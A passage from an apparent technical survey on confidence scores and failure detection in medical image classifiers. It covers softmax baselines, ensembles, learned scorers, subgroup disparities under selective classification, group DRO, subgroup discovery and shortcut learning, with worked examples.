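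Scores based on internal features can also repeat what the MSP measures. Shin and Kim tested distances to training images, both with all classes pooled and within the predicted class only. Used alone, the within-class distances had a failure AUROC 5.6 points higher than the pooled distances. When they combined each distance with the MSP, the difference shrank to about 0.2 points. This is probably because the last layer has already learned to use the features that separate the classes, so a distance that depends on the same features adds little.

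Other methods mainly improve the classifier. SelectiveNet, for example, trains a network with an extra output that decides which images to accept. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports that SelectiveNet did better when softmax confidence replaced this output. It also reports that the Deep Gamblers reserve tended to overfit when the system accepted only a small share of images. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes an earlier proposal to replace the scores of several such methods with softmax confidence. If these networks work best with softmax confidence, their benefit comes from the training rather than the new score.

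Deep ensembles are a partial exception. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, ensembles of five networks came closest to a perfect ranking. The medical benchmark by Bernhardt and colleagues found no consistent gain in ranking from ensembles of three. The difference may come partly from the measure. Rabanser and Papernot used excess AURC, which subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy but doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. A score that ranks images at random has an excess AURC of 0.25 when the classifier gets 30% of images wrong, but only 0.18 when it gets 20% wrong. An ensemble that makes fewer errors can therefore appear to be better at ranking its errors.

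### Learned scorers see few errors

ConfidNet learns to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, usually from the classifier's own training images. If the classifier fits those images almost perfectly, ConfidNet has little to learn from them.

*ShiftGuard* did not test ConfidNet, but its classifier shows how serious the problem can be. The final training loss, which is the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training images, was 0.0068. Two limits follow from this number:

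- A misclassified image has a true class probability of at most 1/2, so its loss is at least 0.69. At most about 1% of the training images can therefore have been wrong, compared with 7.1% of the test images.
- The average true class probability on the training images was at least $e^{-0.0068}$, or 0.993.

A ConfidNet trained on these images could reach a mean squared error below 0.007 on them by giving every image that average as its confidence, even though identical scores cannot rank images. Much of the remaining variation in its target would be between values such as 0.99 and 0.999, and these differences may reflect how well the network memorised each image.

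Held-out images contain a more realistic share of errors, but setting them aside leaves fewer images to train the classifier. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* discusses methods that train the classifier on half the data and use the other half to learn where it makes mistakes. When data is scarce, this can make the classifier worse. *ShiftGuard* held out 1,000 images to fit its combined scores, but the classifier misclassified only 76 of them.

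The shortage of errors can't be the whole explanation, because ConfidNet did beat the MSP on lymph node tissue. When a learned scorer fails to beat the MSP, it may have had too few errors to learn from, or the MSP may already have contained nearly all the information about errors in the features. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could vary the number of errors available for training while keeping the classifier fixed.

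### Unfamiliar images and ambiguous ones

Scores that measure how unusual an image is are useful when some images belong to none of the classes. The argument behind Chow's rule shows how much weight they deserve. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) extends it to a mixture in which a share π of the images belongs to no class. If every accepted error costs 1 and every referral costs *c*, the best policy is to refer an image when

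$$1-m(x)+\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,(1-c)\,u(x)>c.$$

Here *u* is the density of out-of-class images at *x* divided by the density of ordinary ones. If there are no out-of-class images, π is zero and the formula reduces to Chow's rule. If they make up 1% of all images and *c* is 0.2, the formula adds only 0.08 to the error probability of an image with a *u* of 10. That is enough to refer the image if its *m* is 0.85, but not if its *m* is 0.95.

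In ordinary use, most errors are on images that belong to one of the classifier's classes. On these images, a measure of unfamiliarity may add mostly noise. For example, in *ShiftGuard*, Mitra Varun Gogulapati trained a network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and its most common errors were dogs misclassified as cats (67 images) and cats misclassified as dogs (66). These images are hard to tell apart but not unfamiliar.

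Gogulapati then measured how far each image's features were from the average for the predicted class, and used logistic regression to combine this distance with the MSP and entropy:

| Score | Failure AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images | Errors among the 9,000 most trusted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
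| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

Adding the distance lowered failure AUROC by 0.042 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049). Failure detection worsened most among the most trusted predictions, where an undetected error is most dangerous.

The distance still contained some useful information, since wrong predictions were farther from the class average than right ones (0.71 compared with 0.56). Adding it must have made the ranking worse at least partly because of how the scores were combined, as a perfect method could have ignored the distance.

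Gogulapati suggests a cause but does not test it. Most MSPs were close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.074. MSPs of 0.99 and 0.999 are only 0.12 standard deviations apart, even though they imply a tenfold difference in the chance of an error. In a weighted sum, an ordinary difference in distance can outweigh that gap and reorder the confident predictions. The experiment used only one training run, one dataset and a very simple distance measure.

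Shin and Kim had better results with a more careful combination. Their method, CANARY, removes the main directions in which the features vary, since these largely separate the classes. It then measures how far the remainder is from that of training images in the predicted class. It converts this distance and the MSP to percentiles and combines them, using the weights that gave the best ranking on validation images. The MSP received 70% to 95% of the weight.

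Measured by excess AURC, CANARY matched or beat the MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift. The gains were small and depended on how well the MSP already worked. The average failure AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 with one network and from 0.832 to 0.841 with another whose MSP was weaker. The tests covered only everyday images, and the method cannot catch an error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

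### When another signal adds information

A new signal can improve on the softmax output only if it differs between right and wrong predictions that have the same softmax output. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) worked out what this means for the popular method of making small changes to an image and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

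They start with the gap γ between the two largest logits. A small change to the image moves all the logits, and ‖Δ‖ is the size of that movement (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The prediction can change only if

$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

To overtake the predicted class, another class has to gain at least γ on it. For a given ‖Δ‖, the gain is largest when the other class's logit rises by $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sqrt2$ and the predicted class's logit falls by the same amount, for a total of $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$. The prediction therefore can't change unless ‖Δ‖ is at least $\gamma/\sqrt2$. The X-ray with an MSP of 0.73 has a logit gap of 1, so this minimum is 0.71. With an MSP of 0.95, the gap is 3 and the minimum is 2.12.

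Whether a prediction changes therefore depends on the original logits and on how they move. The original logits are already available, so only the movement can add information. For their main result, Kalita and Singh assume that, among images with the same original logits, the movement has the same distribution for right and wrong predictions. Checking for changes then adds nothing to the best score that could be computed from the original logits.

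Kalita and Singh tested the assumption by dividing images into ten groups by logit gap and checking whether the movement could separate right from wrong predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than chance. The test is approximate because images with the same gap can differ in their other logits.

They also compared a consistency score with the MSP in 201 evaluations. The score combined how often the prediction stayed the same under six mild changes to the image, such as a slight rotation, blur or added noise, with how much the confidence moved. On unaltered test images, its average failure AUROC was below the MSP's in every family of networks. For pretrained convolutional networks with a new last layer, the consistency score averaged 0.819 compared with 0.876 for the MSP, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. On retinal scans, the only medical dataset,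 it averaged 0.693 compared with 0.778. The rotation left these tiny scans unchanged, so only five of the six changes had any effect.

Consistency did help when something had inflated the network's confidence. On noisy photographs, its failure AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit gap's. Of the changes made to the images, blurring helped most, probably because it removes some of the noise and so tends to alter predictions that depend on it. Consistency also detected images that an attacker had altered to fool the network, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.37 for the MSP.

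A hospital would find it hard to use the larger gains on noisy images, because they required labelled examples of such images. When Kalita and Singh used other kinds of image damage to learn how to combine consistency with confidence, then tested the combination on noise, failure AUROC improved by only 0.002.

Averaging the softmax outputs over altered copies of an image worked better than checking whether they agreed. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the averaged confidence had a failure AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the MSP. For these networks, either the MSP did not make the best use of the logits or the changes in the logits across copies did contain information about errors. In another group of 13 networks, the averaged confidence had no advantage, and both scores had an AUROC of 0.865.

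### Weak tuning or a narrow choice of rivals?

The MSP needs no tuning, but most competing methods have several settings, and a benchmark that tunes them badly will make the MSP look hard to beat. Bernhardt and colleagues never found settings that made DUQ competitive on two of their datasets, so those results are little evidence of how well a well-tuned DUQ could perform. They chose the dropout rate and the SWAG learning rate using validation data, and set up ConfidNet according to its original code.

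Jaeger and colleagues checked for weak tuning more directly. They tried to reproduce every method's published results, explained each setting they had changed, and concluded that faulty implementations had not caused their findings. They left out one method, OpenHybrid, because they could not reproduce its results even with the original code. Poor implementation can also hurt the MSP; they showed that rounding errors lowered its failure AUROC.

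A stronger objection is that Bernhardt and colleagues compared the MSP with a limited set of alternatives. They picked widely used scores because hospitals were most likely to adopt them. They did not test self-adaptive training, which changes the labels of doubtful images during training and slightly improved the ranking in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments. They also could not test CANARY, which did not exist yet. Its small but consistent gains on everyday images suggest that the MSP can be beaten, at least on those images.

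Bernhardt and colleagues write that they "make no claims" about whether other scores can, or one day will, consistently beat the softmax baseline, and they invite researchers to add new methods to their benchmark.

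## What a confidence threshold does to hidden subgroups

The benchmarks evaluate a confidence score by its average performance across all patients in a test set. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can improve that average while making the accepted predictions less reliable for one group of patients. The risk is greatest when the group is small, the classifier does badly on it, and no label marks its members, because then nobody calculates a separate error rate for them.

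### How labels hide a weak group

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the presence of such unmarked groups "hidden stratification." They say a classifier can do badly on a group because the group is rare, its signs are subtle, its labels are inaccurate, or the classifier relies on shortcuts.

A radiologist looked for hidden subgroups by adding finer labels to existing test sets. In one set of pelvic X-rays, a network found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. It found only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but about 7 of the 12 missed fractures.

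A second test used limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for patients with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. Some of that gap comes from the labels, since only 60% of the X-rays with degenerative disease had the label "abnormal". In the pneumothorax data, where chest drains served as a shortcut, the network's positive predictions were right 90% of the time with a drain and 60% without one.

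Classifiers also perform poorly on some subgroups for less obvious reasons. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that mammography networks were more likely to miss architectural distortion (breast tissue pulled out of its normal shape), even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

Some networks perform well on subgroups where they were expected to do poorly. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* tested a network trained to detect up to 124 findings on chest X-rays. The network's AUROC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form. It also performed well in several clinically important subgroups.

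### Five datasets with a known weak group

Referring doubtful cases can protect a weak group if its members get low confidence scores. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do, using five datasets where earlier research had found a shortcut. It divided each dataset into groups by label and shortcut, but the networks were never given the group memberships.

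| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Smallest group in training | Worst group's accuracy as referrals increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Blond men, 1,387 of 162,770 | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land, 56 of 4,795 | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion or not | Support device | Effusion without a device, 5,467 of 112,100 | Mixed |
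| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it, 2,446 of 269,038 | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Sentence follows, with negation, 1,521 of 206,175 | Rises slowly |

The medical dataset, CheXpert-device, has 156,848 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) with a chest tube, which is a kind of support device. Patients with an effusion but no device may still be undiagnosed, so they are the ones a classifier most needs to find.

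Jones and colleagues chose the training images so that the presence of a device matched the presence of an effusion in 90% of them. This made the shortcut stronger than in the original collection, so the results show what can happen to a hidden subgroup but don't measure how often it happens in hospitals.

Ranking cases by MSP and referring the least confident raised average accuracy on all five datasets. The worst group benefited much less. On MultiNLI, where that group did best, referring half of all cases raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell.

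MC dropout gave similar but slightly worse results overall. Jones and colleagues ran each network ten times with 10% of units switched off and used the spread of the probabilities as the score. They did not test the softmax averaged over the dropout runs, which was usually the better score in the medical benchmarks.

### The margin

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues combine confidence and correctness in one number, the margin. It equals the confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. For two classes, they define confidence as

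$$c=\tfrac12\log\frac{\text{MSP}}{1-\text{MSP}},$$

which is zero when the MSP is 0.5 and puts cases in the same order as the MSP. An X-ray read as "no pneumothorax" with an MSP of 0.73 has a confidence of 0.5. Its margin is 0.5 if the lung is healthy and −0.5 if it has collapsed.

With a threshold of τ, the system accepts a correct prediction if its margin is at least τ and a wrong one if its margin is at most −τ. It refers everything in between. Raising the threshold therefore removes a wider band from the middle of the distribution, and accuracy on the accepted cases depends on how many remain on each side.

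Suppose a classifier's margins follow a bell curve centred at 2 for 90% of patients and one centred at −0.5 for the other 10%, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens when the hospital raises the threshold from 0, where it accepts every prediction, to 1, which corresponds to an MSP of 0.88.

| | All patients | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, threshold 0 | 91.0% | 97.7% | 30.9% |
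| Accuracy among accepted cases, threshold 1 | 96.0% | 99.8% | 17.8% |
| Referred, threshold 1 | 20.4% | 15.7% | 62.5% |
| Accepted but wrong, threshold 0 | 9.0% | 2.3% | 69.1% |
| Accepted but wrong, threshold 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 30.9% |

The last two rows give the generalised risk. Out of 100 patients in the small group, the higher threshold reduces these silent failures from 69 to 31. Raising the threshold can never add silent failures, because it only removes predictions from the accepted set.

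But the threshold also rejects most of the group's correct predictions. The system now accepts predictions for 38 of the group's 100 patients, and only 7 of those predictions are correct. A doctor who knows that accepted predictions are 96% accurate overall would be badly misled about this group. The group's share of silent failures also rises from 77% to 96%.

Failure AUROC for the whole population would hide the problem. In this example it is about 0.83, which would be a respectable result in a medical benchmark. Within the small group it is about 0.34, so wrong predictions there usually have higher confidence than right ones.

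### Why 50% accuracy is the turning point

When the margins follow a bell curve with centre μ and a standard deviation of 1, the odds that a prediction with confidence *c* is right are

$$\frac{e^{-(c-\mu)^2/2}}{e^{-(c+\mu)^2/2}}=e^{2\mu c}.$$

If μ is positive, these odds rise with confidence, so referring the least confident cases improves accuracy. If μ is negative, the odds fall as confidence rises. In the small group, where μ is −0.5, predictions with almost no confidence are right about half the time, compared with 27% at a confidence of 1 and 12% at a confidence of 2. Since μ is positive exactly when more than half of a group's predictions are right, the group's accuracy without referral determines whether the odds rise or fall with confidence.

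Jones and colleagues prove this for a wider family of symmetric distributions. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy that starts at 50% or more, and never increases accuracy that starts below 50%. The distribution must be "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of its cumulative curve never bends upwards to the left of the mean. Bell curves, uniform distributions and equal mixtures of two bell curves of the same width all meet this condition. CelebA fits the result because its worst group's accuracy started below 50%.

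A later study, *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026), offers further support. It tested three vision-language models on Waterbirds with two ways of describing the classes. With the plain descriptions "waterbird" and "landbird", the worst group's error rate was above 50% for all three models and rose as they accepted fewer images. For one model, it rose from 57.2% at about 90% coverage to 60.8% at about 70%. When the descriptions named 200 bird species, the worst group's error rate was at most 30.6% and fell for all three models as they accepted fewer images.

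In the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert-device, the worst group was more than 50% accurate, but its accuracy rose and then fell as the system referred more cases. The result for symmetric distributions does not apply here because the group's margins were skewed to the left, with a long tail of confident mistakes.

A simple example shows how such a tail can produce this pattern. Suppose a group has 100 patients:

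| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 15 |
| Medium | 45 | 5 |
| High | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy is 70% without referral. Referring the low-confidence cases raises it to 79%, but also referring the medium-confidence ones lowers it to 50%. A hospital that checked only a low threshold would conclude that referral helps this group. The real curves are noisier at high thresholds, where few predictions remain.

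### Comparing with a threshold that treats groups alike

Even when referral helps the worst group, it can help the others more. Jones and colleagues measure this with a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, the reference accepts as many correct and as many incorrect predictions as the real system, but picks them at random. Its overall accuracy is therefore the same, and only the accuracy within each group can differ. Hospitals could not use the reference because it requires knowing which predictions are correct.

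In the bell-curve example, raising the threshold to 1 keeps 83.9% of all right predictions and 35.8% of all wrong ones. The reference applies those rates to every group. The small group started with 30.9% right and 69.1% wrong, so its accuracy would be

$$\frac{0.309\times0.839}{0.309\times0.839+0.691\times0.358}=51\%.$$

The real threshold gives 17.8%.

The shortfall also occurs when the group starts above 50%. If the small group's curve is centred at 0.5 instead of −0.5, a threshold of 1 raises its accuracy from 69.1% to 82.2%, compared with 92.4% under the reference. Jones and colleagues prove that the real threshold can never do better than the reference when the worst group's distribution is a copy of the others' shifted to the left, provided it has a shape such as a bell curve. The distributions in CheXpert-device were close to shifted copies, and the MSP did worse than the reference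 at every threshold.

Referral rates can also be unequal. With the species descriptions, Sahoo and colleagues set a threshold to accept about 80% of the Waterbirds images. Their standard score ranks images exactly as the MSP does in a two-class task like this one. For one model, thresholding this score accepted 80.3% of all images but only 67% of the least accepted group. In a hospital, patients in such a group would wait for human review more often, though a lower acceptance rate is appropriate if the model's predictions for them are more often wrong.

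Changing the score did not solve the problem. Sahoo and colleagues tried using the largest logit alone as the score, ignoring its lead over the other class. This reduced the gap in acceptance from 13.3 points to 4.2, but raised the error rate among all accepted images from 9.8% to 12.2%. On NICO++, a set of images of everyday objects in six kinds of surroundings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5.4 to 6.6 points. They also recommend comparing any reduction in the gap with the reduction from random noise, because adding noise to a score also evens out acceptance while letting more errors through.

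### A rare type of breast cancer

The most direct medical test of whether more elaborate scores help an under-represented group comes from pathology. In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) trained networks to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The training images came from two Dutch centres, and the test images in this comparison came from Sweden.

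About 70% of breast cancers are ductal and about 10% are lobular. Lobular cancer spreads in a less obvious pattern, and pathologists also find it harder to detect. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues built a test set for each type, each with 3,480 small image patches of tumour. Both sets use the same 3,480 healthy patches, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the tumours.

The table shows how well three scores separated correct from incorrect predictions when the classifier labelled a patch "tumour" at a probability above 0.5. The ensemble had five networks, and test-time augmentation used 50 altered copies of each patch. The ensemble and augmentation scores each rank patches in the same order as the MSP of the averaged prediction.

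| | Ductal | Lobular |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 93.9% | 82.3% |
| Failure AUROC, single softmax | 0.829 | 0.663 |
| Failure AUROC, test-time augmentation | 0.842 | 0.669 |
| Failure AUROC, deep ensemble | 0.842 | 0.678 |

The classifier made nearly three times as many errors on the lobular set, and the scores were much worse at detecting them. The ensemble improved failure AUROC by 1.5 points on lobular cancer and 1.3 points on ductal cancer, but the gap between the two cancers was over 16 points. The ensemble's five networks were trained on the same data and apparently had much the same weakness.

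Because the healthy patches were identical, the accuracies imply that the classifier missed between 23% and 35% of the lobular tumour patches, compared with at most 12% of the ductal ones.

With the decision threshold lowered to 0.1, the classifier found more of the tumours, but its remaining errors were harder to detect. Accuracy on the lobular set rose to 85.4%, while the failure AUROC of the single softmax fell to 0.574, close to chance. This drop follows partly from how the score is defined. The classifier now misses a tumour only if it gives "tumour" a probability below 0.1, so every missed tumour has a maximum softmax probability (MSP) above 0.9.

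Pocevičiūtė and colleagues did not test MC dropout separately on the two cancer types. On the full Swedish set, at a decision threshold of 0.5, MC dropout had a failure AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.779 for the single softmax. They used 50 passes with half the units in one layer switched off, and they note that another dropout rate might have worked better.

The study cannot show whether the network does worse on lobular cancers because they were rare in training or because they are harder to classify, and it does not give their number in the Dutch training data. Its results are for small patches, while a pathologist decides about a whole slide. They agree with the dermoscopy benchmark, where no score worked well on lesion types absent from training.

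### Training for the worst group

If a threshold widens gaps that already exist, one remedy is to close them before setting it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does this by changing what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a group with 5% of the images has only 5% of the influence. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

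$$L=\max_g\;\big(\text{average loss in group } g\big)$$

Suppose one network has a loss of 0.10 on the large group and 1.50 on the small one, while another has 0.25 and 0.40. With 5% of the images in the small group, the average losses are 0.17 and 0.26, so the first network is better under ordinary training, which minimizes the average. Group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss, which is lower for the second network (0.40 instead of 1.50).

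Jones and colleagues trained networks with group DRO on all five datasets. The accuracy gaps between groups became much smaller, and referral steadily improved accuracy in the worst group at about the same rate as the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The margins also became more alike across groups, although group DRO does not directly aim for this, and that similarity explains why a single threshold worked better.

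There were a few exceptions at low coverage. On MultiNLI, accuracy dropped in two groups when the system accepted only about 20% of cases. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found that 17 were mislabelled. Some apparent silent failures in a small group may therefore be labelling mistakes.

Group DRO's main limitation is that it requires a group label for every training image. For the chest X-rays, that means a label for whether each of 112,100 images shows a support device. Group DRO does not help with a group that nobody has thought to label.

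### Finding groups without labels

Subgroup discovery is the automatic search for groups of images on which a classifier performs poorly. In an early version, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took all the test images of one class, clustered them by their features, and compared the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of X-rays in the high-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A radiologist comparing the clusters could well have spotted this difference. However, the method did not separate the known subgroups in the limb X-rays.

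Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a more flexible method:

1. A separate network, pretrained on general images and text, turns each image into a list of features.
2. The program combines these features with the classifier's softmax output.
3. It divides the validation images into 15 groups, so that images within a group have similar features and similar outputs.
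4. It assigns each test image to one of these groups, and the researchers calculate the classifier's accuracy in each.

On skin lesions, this uncovered a group of 738 images on which the classifier was only 5% accurate. Comparing patients by age or sex, or lesions by size or colour, had not revealed such a large gap. Only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors were benign lesions that the classifier called malignant, and the immediate harm would be unnecessary examinations rather than missed cancers.

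In a study of 223,228 chest X-rays, the same team then looked for groups on which a classifier that detects an enlarged heart performs poorly (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*). Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex or other findings. In one group, made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the classifier detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts.

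The worst discovered group is less informative than its low accuracy suggests. The classifier labeled almost every image in it positive, so its accuracy is roughly the share of patients who have the condition, here 61%. Because the method uses the softmax output to form groups, it can produce a group defined mainly by that output, which a confidence score already uses. Groups whose error rates differ despite similar softmax outputs are more useful for failure detection.

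The researchers could not explain every group. Two groups looked much the same in the recorded data, yet the classifier found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. The groups also depended on which network extracted the image features. Four groups were linked to lung disease when that network was trained on biomedical images, but none were with the general-purpose network.

Discovered groups can replace missing group labels in group DRO, but the evidence is limited. One weak group contained many patients with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the classifier with membership in that group as the group label, and balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases (the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The pacemaker annotations covered only 200 test images, so the 3.2-point gain could easily be due to chance.

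A hospital could also use discovered groups without retraining the classifier. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients from groups on which the classifier performs poorly to a specialist, whatever it predicts. That would catch confident errors that any MSP threshold would miss, as long as the hospital can recognise these groups and has enough staff to review their cases.

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPRA, which estimates named attributes from the image, such as the patient's age band or the image quality, instead of searching for unknown clusters. It corrects these estimates using a small set of images with complete records. Because the attributes are named, clinicians can see which one goes with the errors, which they could not learn from a cluster alone. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from having records for 2% to 5% of the images.

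Li and colleagues added CAPRA to five training methods on three datasets of retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the exception, on chest X-rays, it fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. With automatically discovered groups, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was only 20.5% on skin lesions and 48.1% on chest X-rays. With CAPRA's attributes, it rose to 33.2% and 61.4%. Even the best of the five combinations reached only 49.4% on skin lesions.

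CAPRA can only check attributes that someone has listed. For chest X-rays, Li and colleagues listed sex, age band and two descriptions of how the image was taken, but not support devices. The task was to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert, the collection from which Jones and colleagues built their X-ray dataset.

None of these discovery studies measured what happens when a hospital refers low-confidence cases from the groups they found. Researchers could measure this from their existing predictions by plotting accuracy against coverage for each discovered group and comparing each curve with the group-agnostic reference.

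## Whether any score catches shortcut errors

A confidence score can flag a shortcut error, such as a missed pneumothorax in a patient without a chest drain, only if it uses information other than the shortcut.

### How a shortcut produces a confident error

The problem starts in training:

1. The cue is easy to learn. A drain is a bright tube with sharp edges, while a small pneumothorax may show only as a thin line near the edge of the lung.
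2. Using the cue lowers the training loss. The labels give the diagnosis but not the reason for it. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, note that networks tend to learn the simpler or less noisy of two features. Large networks may then memorise the few exceptions instead of learning the signs of disease.
3. The last layer gives the cue a large weight because it predicts the label so well.
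4. A film with a misleading cue therefore ends up on the wrong side of the decision boundary, often far from it. The distance is proportional to the gap between the two logits, so a large distance means a high maximum softmax probability (MSP).

Suppose half of the training films show a pneumothorax, and 95% of those have a drain, compared with 5% of the others. A drain then multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 19, and the absence of a drain divides them by 19. On the logit scale, that is a shift of log 19, or 2.94, in either direction. If the visible signs of a collapsed lung add *s*, and are independent of the drain within each class, an ideal network gives an untreated patient a logit gap of *s* − 2.94:

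| Visible signs, *s* | Logit gap | Prediction | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | No pneumothorax: wrong | 0.95 |
| 1 | −1.94 | No pneumothorax: wrong | 0.87 |
| 2 | −0.94 | No pneumothorax: wrong | 0.72 |
| 3.5 | 0.56 | Pneumothorax: right | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.06 | Pneumothorax: right | 0.74 |

The network's confidence is highest for the patient whose collapsed lung is hardest to see. At a threshold of 0.8, the system would accept two of the three errors and refer both correct predictions.

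The MSP could still look good on the whole test set. A treated patient with an *s* of 1 has a logit gap of 3.94 and an MSP of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for an untreated patient with the same signs. Most patients in this example are like the treated one, so the errors would mostly have lower MSPs than the correct predictions.

Real networks may be more confident than this ideal one. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) compared networks trained on chest X-rays with artificial cues that matched the label perfectly to networks trained on nearly identical X-rays without the cues. According to the summary of this result in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), the networks trained with the cues were overconfident.

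Pedersen and colleagues then studied real drains, using the image encoder of a medical vision-language model. Among films without a pneumothorax, the model was more confident when a drain was present. A misleading cue could have this effect, but the measure doesn't show which diagnosis the model was confident in. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of the five films the researchers checked by eye, three had a drain despite the label "no drain".

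### A network that relied on the patient's sex

A shortcut can be almost invisible in ordinary testing. In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays from CheXpert. They selected the training images so that sex predicted the disease, with 10,400 images of healthy women and 10,400 of men with an effusion, but only 546 of healthy men and 546 of women with an effusion.

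They tested the network on validation images with the same link between sex and disease, with no link, and with the link inverted. The last column shows the calculated score for a detector that identifies sex perfectly but cannot detect effusions.

| Test images | AUROC for effusion | AUROC of a pure sex detector |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, same link | 0.985 | 0.95 |
| No link | 0.805 | 0.50 |
| Inverted link | 0.458 | 0.05 |

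The network did slightly worse than guessing when the link was inverted, but a developer who looked only at the validation images would have thought it nearly perfect.

However, the network had learned to detect more than the patient's sex, since it beat the pure sex detector on all three tests. By a rough estimate from the published values, it scored a patient with an effusion above a healthy patient of the same sex about 90% of the time, but scored a woman with an effusion above a healthy man only about 41% of the time. The network could therefore recognise many effusions, but the patient's sex often affected its score more than the effusion did.

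The features still contained information about the disease, which leaves some room for a better confidence score. The experiment did not measure confidence, so it doesn't show how many of the errors an MSP threshold would have caught.

### What each score would need

Each type of score could catch a shortcut error under different conditions, and researchers have tested only some of them:

| Score | What would lower confidence in a shortcut error | Evidence |
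|---|---|---|
| MSP, entropy | Signs of disease that nearly offset the cue | Chest X-rays with a support device as the shortcut |
| MC dropout | Passes that lose the cue but keep the signs of disease | The same X-rays, using only the spread of the outputs |
| Deep ensemble | Networks that rely on different features | Handwritten digits |
| Feature distance | An image unlike the training images of the predicted class | Medical images with unfamiliar objects, but no learned shortcut |
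| Learned scorer | Enough training errors caused by the cue | Reasoning only |

In the support-device experiment by Jones and colleagues, referring cases with a low MSP was less helpful for the group misled by the shortcut than a baseline that treated all groups alike.

MC dropout is unlikely to remove a cue that many features carry, since switching off a few of them barely changes the prediction.

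A feature distance can miss these errors for a different reason. An untreated pneumothorax film, like most healthy films, shows no drain, so its features may be close to those of the healthy class that the network wrongly predicts. This is more likely if the network has discarded the rest of the image. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) studied this loss of information with handwritten digits, adding a small white patch to the even ones. They used a theoretical model of very wide networks to estimate how much information about the image the features retained. This information rose early in training, then dropped sharply as the network came to rely on the patch. It dropped much less when only some of the even digits had the patch, so an imperfect medical shortcut may leave more information for a score to use.

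Feature distances can also miss objects that were absent from training. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors of unfamiliar images in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. In a skin lesion classifier, the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for detecting red ink, which is closer to the colour of the lesions, than for black ink. They traced the difference to directions in which the features already vary a lot, which the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight. A learned shortcut should be even harder to detect this way, since images with the cue in the training data add to the normal variation.

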